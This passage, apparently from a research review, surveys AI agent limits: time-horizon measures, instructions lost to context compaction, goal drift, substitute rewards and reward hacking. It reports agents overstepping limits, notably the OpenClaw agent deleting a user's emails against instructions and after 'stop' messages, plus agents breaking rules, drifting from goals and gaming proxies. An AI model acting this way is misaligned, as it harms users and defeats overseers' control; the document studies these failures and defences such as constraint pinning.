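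The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are consistently too long or too short.

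The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would not show how far ahead a model plans. METR (2026) explains that it measures how much human labour a model can replace, and that models usually finish much faster than people. A task that takes a programmer 12 hours may consist of dozens of small repairs, each followed by a test that passes or fails. An agent can complete it by fixing whatever failed in the latest test, without planning beyond the next repair.

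An agent may also take a far-sighted action without weighing its consequences. A model that has often been rewarded for making a backup before changing a database may make one out of habit. This works as long as new tasks resemble the ones in training, but the model might not take a precaution it has never practised.

The tasks also leave out many distant consequences. A benchmark usually scores the work when the agent finishes, so code that passes every test today counts as a success even if nobody can maintain it next year. METR notes that all of its tasks were self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require collaboration. Models have done less well on work whose value is hard to check, which is a closer test of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated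 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly above its standard for this task, while models from a year earlier fell clearly below it.

A model can also have a short time horizon for reasons other than short-sighted planning. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on reading the screen, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A model that misreads a button can fail a two-minute task even if it plans far ahead.

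A researcher could measure how much weight an agent gives to the future by keeping the length of the task fixed and varying only the delay before a reward. The traps set by Wang, Wu and colleagues come close to this, because the step that looks best at first leads to a worse result. Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine for months, make early choices matter later, but they also test memory and arithmetic.

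## Instructions lost to limited memory

An agent that plans well can still fail at a long task if it loses an instruction. A courier who forgets that one customer wanted a parcel before eleven still knows every address on her list, so her round seems to be going well. Language-model agents make similar mistakes when a job produces more text than their context window can hold.

### How an agent continues after its window fills

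A language model does not remember the earlier steps of a job by itself. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, keeps a history of the instructions, the model's messages, the commands run and their output. At each step the scaffold sends this history to the model, carries out the action the model chooses and adds the result, so the history keeps growing.

Once the history reaches a set size, the scaffold shortens it. It can delete the oldest messages or replace old command output with a short placeholder, but the usual method is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model usually writes the summary itself, typically when the context window is 90 to 95 per cent full. The scaffold then discards the old history and starts a new one that contains the system prompt (standing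 instructions, usually from the developer), the summary and a request to continue. After that, the model can use only the parts of the old history that are in the summary or that it can look up again in its files.

A single compaction can remove most of an agent's context. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, cite a record of 13 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which the median compaction removed 72.8 per cent of the context. In their own experiments on repairing software, clearing old command output hardly changed how often a Qwen model succeeded. Summarizing saved about as many tokens but lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. The scaffold always kept the task instruction word for word, so the model had lost only details of its work.

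### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program she had installed on a computer at home. She told the agent "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it began deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

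Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, while *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, says she lost hundreds of emails.

Yue says that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This fits with the same routine having worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction only in the chat, which is the part of the history that compaction rewrites. But the lost instruction cannot explain why the agent kept deleting emails after Yue sent "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". An earlier compaction could not have removed these new messages,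 though they may not have reached the model until it had finished what it was doing.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation 100 times. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had tools to list, read and delete emails. Its instructions were to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The scaffold compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a short message, such as "continue", that did not authorize any deletion.

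The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the rule out (37 per cent). These results support Yue's explanation as a general mechanism, but they cannot confirm what happened on her computer.

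When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had dropped the rule and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. If someone repeats the rule after such a summary, the agent has two conflicting instructions.

### Why working rules disappear first

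Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the job, so it tends to leave out rules that it needs only to do the job correctly. For example, an agent needs to know what it is building and how far it has got, but it can continue without knowing that it must not use the internet.

The experiments tested four models on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a command-line program without its source code, and training a small language model. The limit on how large the history could grow before compaction varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest limit, and no more than about twice at the highest.

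Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with large context windows that compacted often enough to be informative. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest limit. Judging by scores alone, the newer models appear to lose little in compaction.

The program-building task came with three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Each new summary draws on the one before it, so lost rules are not recovered.

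Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Part of the rise in omissions from the first summary to the tenth may therefore come from the GPT models making up more of the runs that reached a tenth summary.

The agent can recover most other things it loses, so the scores do not show the loss. It can reread its code to see which features it has finished, but a rule against using the internet leaves no trace in the code. Salle and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, from which a language model extracted 269 instructions. Summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone, about six times the rate. The exact ratio is uncertain because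 6.2 per cent is only about six instructions.

When an agent breaks a rule that it has lost from memory, the loss may not be the cause. In the program-building runs where agents cheated, they started cheating before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that breaking a rule could even lead to its loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it in its summary.

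Wang and colleagues measured the loss under more controlled conditions. They studied what they call side constraints, instructions that don't change the main task but determine which ways of doing it are acceptable, such as "Show me the draft before sending anything." They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into long records of chats, tool use and online research, usually once, in the user's first message. They then compacted the records with several models and methods.

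Only 17 per cent of the constraints were preserved on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none, because the constraint was at the start. These conditions were harsher than most real sessions, because the inserted constraints were unrelated to the surrounding work and the average chat record combined pieces of 128 separate conversations. But no method preserved more than 28.6 per cent of 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests.

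Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive by stressing it. In the tool-use records, with one standard summary prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9 per cent of plainly worded constraints, 22 per cent when the user introduced them as important, and 24 per cent when the user also said that they applied for the rest of the session. Constraints near the end of the record usually survived more often than those near the start. The length of the record mattered more than the wording. With only 10,000 tokens to summarize, retention reached about 90 per cent in the tool-use records. Compacting early might therefore preserve more constraints each time, but the agent would have to compact more often and could lose a constraint each time.

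### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what agents do once a rule is lost from memory. In each episode, a simulated workplace assistant first received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It worked on other things until the scaffold compacted its history, then received a request it could only carry out by breaking the rule. A program, rather than a model, checked the resulting action. Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models, covering nine rules and several ways of handling the history.

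No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 per cent of episodes. When they were given no rule, they took the forbidden action 47 per cent of the time, so compaction brought them most of the way back to how they behaved without the rule.

Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether 81 of the compacted histories still contained the rule. Agents broke none of the rules that remained and 40 per cent of those that were missing. The omissions probably caused the violations. When Chen edited the summaries directly, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60 per cent of episodes when its summary omitted them and in none when the same summary included them. It also obeyed them in a long, uncompacted history, so the length of the text was not the cause.

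Whether an agent follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7 per cent of the time with its own summaries and 53 per cent of the time with summaries by DeepSeek-V4. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for the summaries could therefore make a reliable agent break its rules much more often.

The effect also depended heavily on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local policies, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write in English, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models have already learned in training to refuse many requests that violate general safety norms, so they don't need a reminder, whereas a company's spending limit exists only in the text that the company gives the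 agent.

Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which makes the 30 per cent figure a poor estimate for everyday use. With a limit of 300 words, 88 per cent of the rules survived in the summaries and agents broke 7 per cent of them. With a limit of 15 words, 23 per cent survived and violations rose to 28 per cent. On the other hand, most of these tests involved a single compaction, and violations reached 78 per cent after four in a row.

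### Storing rules apart from the summary

The obvious remedy is to stop relying on the summary to preserve the rules. In Chen's version, constraint pinning, the scaffold stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. With pinning, the violation rate fell to zero for all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, which is negligible in a history of 10,000 or more.

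A reminder might make an agent refuse too much, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. Agents completed 99 per cent of these requests with pinned rules, compared with 90 per cent when the rule appeared only in the full history. Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated in a form the scaffold can copy, so it would not preserve an expectation that the user never put into words.

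Wang and colleagues automated the search for lasting constraints. A small model reads each message from the user and adds any constraints it finds to a list, which the scaffold attaches to the summary. To test whether a model obeyed a constraint, the researchers asked it to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Type of record | Constraints kept by the summary | Constraints kept in the list | Obeyed with summary alone | Obeyed with list added |
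|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Models given only a summary did barely better than chance. Asking the summarizing model to pay special attention to constraints helped, but in the chat records it still kept fewer than 40 per cent of them.

A developer can also put a rule in the system prompt, if the scaffold preserves that prompt. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations of rules in the system prompt, but it raised violations of the same rules by 50 points when they came from a user and by 45 points when they came from an entry in the agent's memory. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file that, according to Tom's Hardware, survives compaction. Such a file helps only if the scaffold reloads it after compaction or the agent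 opens it.

Saving everything may not be enough, because an agent that does not know a rule is missing has little reason to search for it. Salle and colleagues tried writing the whole history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores did not improve for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Goal drift

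Some agents depart from an instruction that is still in their context, as the inbox agent did in 13 sessions after the researchers repeated the rule. When this happens gradually over a long task, researchers call it goal drift. An agent that has forgotten a rule will usually obey it once the rule is repeated, but an agent that has drifted still has the rule in its context, so repeating it may not help.

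Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profits, or in other runs to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from colleagues and investors then argued for the opposite goal without ever ordering the agent to change. The drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

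$\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal when nobody pressures it to do otherwise, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when given a simple statement of the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the model that this was its only goal and to ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

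That remedy was not enough in another version, where the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always returned to the original goal, even after 64 rounds. Agents failed to sell stocks they already held more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

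Only part of the drift seems to come from the amount of text since the original instruction. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long string of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the phase with meaningless replies that appeared to come from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

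A follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), *Inherited Goal Drift*, supports that explanation. They put newer models in the same fund with the goal of making a profit. Under 30 rounds of pressure, models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly drifted. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction.

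Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted deviating from its goal across the tests. In the hardest test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary environmental goal for 32 rounds and then failed for ten more to return to the goal of making a profit. Most of the newer models recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, so they evidently had not forgotten it, but they did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

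Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini also fell short after taking over from the older model, but it followed the goal consistently once Menon and colleagues specified that the money available to invest included the value of stocks the fund already held. Tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent decided which patients to treat first, suggest that the effect of an inherited record also depends heavily on the task.

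Agents can also drift because the assigned goal conflicts with values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then had them complete 12 programming requests in a row. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one pair of experiments, the rule was either to skip a security check to save time or to always run the check.

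GPT-5 mini skipped the check at first, as instructed, but by the ninth request it was performing it in all ten runs. It drifted little in the opposite direction, when the rule required security and the comments favored speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy when their rule was to pass on users' records without anonymizing them. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which gave up a rule that protected privacy after reading comments that full records were more useful, and told the user it was doing so.

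Some of these departures may have been reasonable. According to the most forceful comments, outside auditors had found a critical privacy violation and new rules applied immediately. A human programmer might also have stopped following the old rule, or at least asked which rule to follow. Pinning the rule would not have prevented the drift, because Saebo and colleagues had put it in the system prompt, where it stayed throughout.

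## Substitute goals built into limited agents

A limited agent can start with a goal that differs from its designer's objective, rather than drift away from a goal it once pursued, and sometimes this serves the designer's objective better. The simulated farm managers in the study by Singhi and colleagues scored ten times higher on their original goal when they had to reach a different one first.

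*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives a simpler example from chess. A programmer who cares only about winning might still reward a program for capturing the opponent's queen, because the win is usually too far ahead for the program to find, while the capture may be only two moves away.

### The optimal reward problem

Most reinforcement-learning systems use one reward function for two purposes. It measures how well the agent does, and it also guides the agent's learning and planning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. An objective reward function expresses what the designer wants, and an internal reward function guides the agent. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal function that makes the agent score highest on the objective one. In Sorg's notation, the solution is

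$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

Here $R_O$ is the objective reward function and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of internal reward functions the designer considers. The agent $G(R)$ is guided by the internal function $R$ and acts in the environment $M$. This produces a history $h$ of everything the agent observes and does. The designer gives that history the score $U_{R_O}(h)$.

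A designer can solve the problem by brute force, running the same agent with each candidate internal reward and keeping the one that produces the best score. The search happens outside the agent, which receives only the internal reward. If the candidates include the designer's own objective, $R_O$, the chosen reward does at least as well as $R_O$. It can do better only if the agent is limited, because an agent without limits already gets the highest possible score when it pursues $R_O$ directly.

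### A bird that looks for worms

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the idea on a simulated bird. The bird lives on nine squares arranged as three corridors, which join at the left and are closed at the right. A worm lies at the closed end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the closed end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

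In the first experiment, the bird sees the whole grid but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It may need to look eight steps ahead to find the reward for a worm. A bird that looks four steps ahead often finds no reward in any direction, so it picks a direction at random.

The substitute reward adds a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently:

$$R = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

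$\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bird gets no bonus for repeating an action after one step, and 90 per cent of the full bonus for repeating it after ten. The weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ determine how much eating and the bonus each count. The bonus makes the bird search the corridors systematically instead of wandering.

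The researchers looked for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird acts at random whatever its reward, so the substitute made no difference. At depth 8 or more the bird can always plan a route to the worm, and no substitute could improve on the designer's objective. At the depths in between, the substitute helped considerably, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

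In the second experiment, the bird could plan practically without limit but could see a worm only when they were on the same square. It also kept no record of which corridors it had already checked.

| Bird | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Pursues the designer's objective | 0.0000086 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 |
| Pursues the substitute | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 |

The bird with the designer's objective ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Singh and colleagues explain that the first bird's model of the world "hallucinates" worms where it has found them before. These false predictions keep the bird stuck, although the next worm is always in another corridor. Planning further ahead cannot help because the plans depend on the same faulty model.

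The best substitute goal weighted eating at only 0.147 and the bonus at 0.989. The bird still had a wrong model, but it kept moving because repeating the same actions earned little reward. It found about 65 per cent as many worms as the unbounded bird, which also could not see distant worms but kept track of where the next one might be.

The best substitute goal depends on the agent's limits. In a third experiment, the bird could not tell two squares of a dark room apart. With the designer's objective, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best substitute penalized places where the bird's predictions were often wrong, so the bird took the long way around. This raised its intake from 0.0138 worms per step to 0.0895, close to the optimum of 0.0903.

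The researchers designed these small worlds to expose particular limits, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of what to expect on larger problems. But they also improved an agent's performance on a standard test, in which it swings a jointed arm above a line, by rewarding the agent for the height of the arm's tip.

### Desires that evolution supplied

Natural selection favours creatures that leave more descendants, yet people want food, sex and company for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that a creature with a perfect understanding of cause and effect would do best to want only descendants. Real creatures lack that understanding. Nobody is born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time, and nobody could learn by trial and error in one lifetime how each nutrient affects healthy births.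 Selection can slightly strengthen a taste for carrots much more easily than it can supply such knowledge. If creatures that like carrots have more offspring, the taste spreads, even though none of them understands why it helps.

In the model, a creature decides whether to eat based on a poor estimate, $\delta$, of how much eating will change its chance of reproducing. In one example, when the estimate is $\delta$, the true change averages $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$, so eating is worthwhile even when the creature thinks it makes no difference. Suppose selection adds a pleasure $y$ to eating, so that the creature eats whenever $\delta + y$ is above zero. The best value is $y = \tfrac{1}{3}$, because the creature is then undecided at $\delta = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, where the average true change is $\tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{6} = 0$.

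If the creature's estimates were accurate, the best $y$ would be zero. The strength of a desire therefore reflects the mistakes a creature would make without it, not how useful the act is. A creature that likes sex and knows courtship leads to it needs no separate desire to court.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) instead assume that happiness has a highest and a lowest level, and that a creature can't feel very small differences in it. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a gatherer can't feel a difference below 0.05. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, a tree with 53 pieces feels the same as one with 50. If the whole rise happens between 45 and 55 pieces, the difference is 0.3 and she picks the better tree. That range has to move when her usual harvest changes. According to Rayo and Becker, this is why people get used to success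 and compare themselves with others.

The same reasoning may explain play. Singh and colleagues simulated animals that could open boxes and had one step to eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first half of each animal's life. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions made opening a box slightly more rewarding than leaving it shut. Animals with this reward practised opening boxes when there was nothing to eat, so they had already learned to open them when food appeared.

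All three models show that such desires would have been useful, but establishing that they evolved for these reasons would require evidence about ancestral environments.

### Substitutes that agents learn

A training process can produce a substitute goal that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues call a system proxy-aligned if it searches for ways to achieve a proxy that correlated with the designer's objective during training. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's internal goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, so it cleans well until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. They argue that training may favour a proxy because it is often simpler to represent or quicker to compute than the objective. The substitute goal would then result from the agent's limits, as the bird's did.

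The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and went to where it used to be, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Another of the games, in which agents needed keys to open chests, more closely resembles the evolutionary examples. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that the agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys, including the half they could not use, because they had learned to value keys in themselves.

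Researchers have to rule out a loss of skill before they can call this a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did so in a similar game by counting the keys each agent carried. No test level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was still able to collect things but was collecting the wrong ones.

None of these experiments establishes that limited computation caused the substitution. As in the example of the red doors, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, so an unlimited learner would face the same ambiguity. Limits may still affect which goal the agent learns, since a small network can detect the direction of travel more easily than it can recognize a coin.

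Evidence from language models is thinner. In an older test described in *Institutional AI*, the model Gopher had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked a question even when there were no unknowns. A learned habit could explain this without any internal goal, just as it could explain why GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in the grid experiment.

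The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The experiment shows a change in the models' abilities, but it doesn't show that any of them has the goal of convincing people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents may learn to appear correct in the same way, and that even a small difference from the intended objective can affect many later actions in a long task. The usual remedy is to score each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. This has worked mainly in mathematics, where each step is easy to check, and there is no evidence yet that it would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

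### Lifting the limit

Suppose the bird from the second experiment gets full sight of the grid, an accurate model and unlimited planning, but keeps its substitute reward. With the same abilities, a bird rewarded only for eating worms would go straight from each worm to the next and eat 0.158 per step, or about one every six steps.

The upgraded bird can take five actions on each of the nine squares: four moves, which may only bump it into a wall, and eating, which does nothing if no worm is there. The layout allows another routine, a round of 45 steps that includes every action on every square exactly once. A bird that repeats this round waits 45 steps before repeating any action on the same square, so it earns nearly the full bonus at each step. The table compares the average of each reward per step under the two routines, with recency counted separately for each action on each square.

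| Routine | Worms | Bonus for unrepeated actions | Reward for eating | Total internal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to each worm | 0.158 | 0.929 | 0.023 | 0.952 |
| Round of 45 actions | 0.044 | 0.967 | 0.007 | 0.974 |

The round earns slightly more internal reward but yields less than a third as many worms. The bird might do better still by timing its round to pass the worms it can see, so its best plan is probably a compromise. But it would not go straight for the worms, because it now pursues variety and eating is secondary. The bird knows where every worm is, so this is not an error of judgment. Variety served the designer only because a bird that kept trying different actions came across worms it could not see.

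Sorg ran an experiment in which the limit was time. An agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them to catch fish, worth 1 each. To fish, it had to carry a worm across a grid without eating it, which took about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, which were too short for fishing to be worthwhile, the best internal reward strongly favoured worms and penalized fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish. When agents with each of these rewards ran for longer, the one with the short-lifetime reward kept eating worms, and the other overtook it.

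Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible outcome. In a version of their example, an agent waits 100 steps on average for an opportunity. It must then spend one step on unpleasant preparation, worth −1, before it reaches its goal, worth 100, and starts waiting again. Each cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

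Now suppose the designer rewards preparation with 5 points to speed up learning. Completing cycles earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the preparation stage earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore prepares forever and never reaches the goal, earning −1 per step by the designer's original measure. The theorem covers only this small example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the best outcomes are rare and an agent can easily repeat the steps that lead to them.

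### Whether a learner would revise its goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't make an agent drop a substitute goal that has stopped being useful, because it changes the agent's predictions and policy but not its reward function. So with more practice, the upgraded bird would keep making its rounds and get better at them.

Learning does cancel the effect of one kind of added reward, the shaping reward, which engineers sometimes use to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. For many agents, shaping rewards work just like different starting estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. A shaping reward could not have helped the bird that could not see distant worms, because that bird needed a lasting change in its behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues, animals show a similar difference. A signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its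 appeal when food stops following it, but the chance to explore stays attractive without being paired with food.

Researchers have also built agents that revise their rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, describe a method that adjusts the weights of the internal reward while the agent acts, in whichever direction improves the designer's score. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, divide an agent into a critic that chooses the internal reward and an actor that pursues it. They found that when computation was limited, using part of it for the critic worked better than using all of it to plan for the designer's objective.

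An agent of either kind would probably give up the bonus for variety once it could see the worms. It could do so because it receives the objective reward at every step, so the designer's objective still determines which substitute goal it follows. The bird in the foraging experiments received only the internal reward, as would any agent whose designer stops giving feedback after training.

An agent might instead work out what its designer wanted, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to change its goal. The upgraded bird would judge a new goal by its current one, and going straight for worms lowers its reward under the current goal from 0.974 to 0.952. Similarly, in an example from Sorg, people can stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless.

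People sometimes overrule such desires because they have other goals, as when someone who loves sugar goes on a diet to be healthy. An agent could likewise give up a substitute if it also had a strong enough goal of doing what its designer wants. Language models may be closer to this than the bird is, since their training rewards them for following instructions.

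## Exploiting a flawed measure of success

The simulated birds pursued a substitute goal because they could not see or plan far enough to do well with the real one. Designers have limits too. They cannot write down everything they want or check all of it afterwards, so they often reward a proxy, such as the courier firm's parcel count.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them to control the economy. For example, when a delivery firm pays its couriers by the hour, those who deliver the most parcels are probably good at the job. If the firm starts paying by the parcel, some of them leave boxes in the rain, and a high count no longer identifies a good courier.

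Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flawed measure of success. The designer's limits make it possible, and the agent's ability determines how far the agent can exploit the measure.

### When a proxy is safe

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which proxies an agent cannot hack. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy score while making the agent do worse on the designer's objective.

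| Way of working | Value to the firm | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 |
| Careful | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks the three correctly, so a courier who must pick one of them cannot hack it. But suppose she can also toss a coin each morning to choose between careless and careful work, which averages 1.5 on both scales. If she switches from this to ordinary work every day, her proxy score rises to 2 while her value to the firm falls to 1.

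Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost universal. If an agent can randomize freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy, including random mixtures, exactly as the objective does, and useless ones that give every policy the same score. Other unhackable proxies exist when the agent must choose from a finite list of policies. The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, and a weak agent may never find it.

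### Draining what the measure omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains how a proxy that includes only good things can still cause harm. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world that all draw on the same limited resources, and gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of those attributes.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of their scores. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

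Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no score can fall below zero. The table shows these scores as an agent raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally.

| Revenue + engagement (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
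| 12.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 14.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

At the start, the agent can raise the proxy by 7 points for each point it takes from the omitted attributes. By the time the proxy reaches 14, raising it by another point takes about 7 points from those attributes. An agent too weak to raise the proxy above 10 would produce the best possible website, while a perfect optimizer would leave the website worse than it started.

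Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. How much harm this does depends on how low the minimum is and whether gains elsewhere can make up for the loss. If the four scores only had to add up to no more than 20, the agent could trade one attribute for another without changing the total. If no attribute can rise or fall forever while the total stays acceptable, the loss can become arbitrarily large, given low enough minimums.

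Two possible remedies also follow from the model. The robot could avoid changing attributes that its proxy leaves out, or the designer could give it a new proxy from time to time as the situation changes. She cannot just stop the robot at the peak because she cannot measure the total, which is why she used a proxy.

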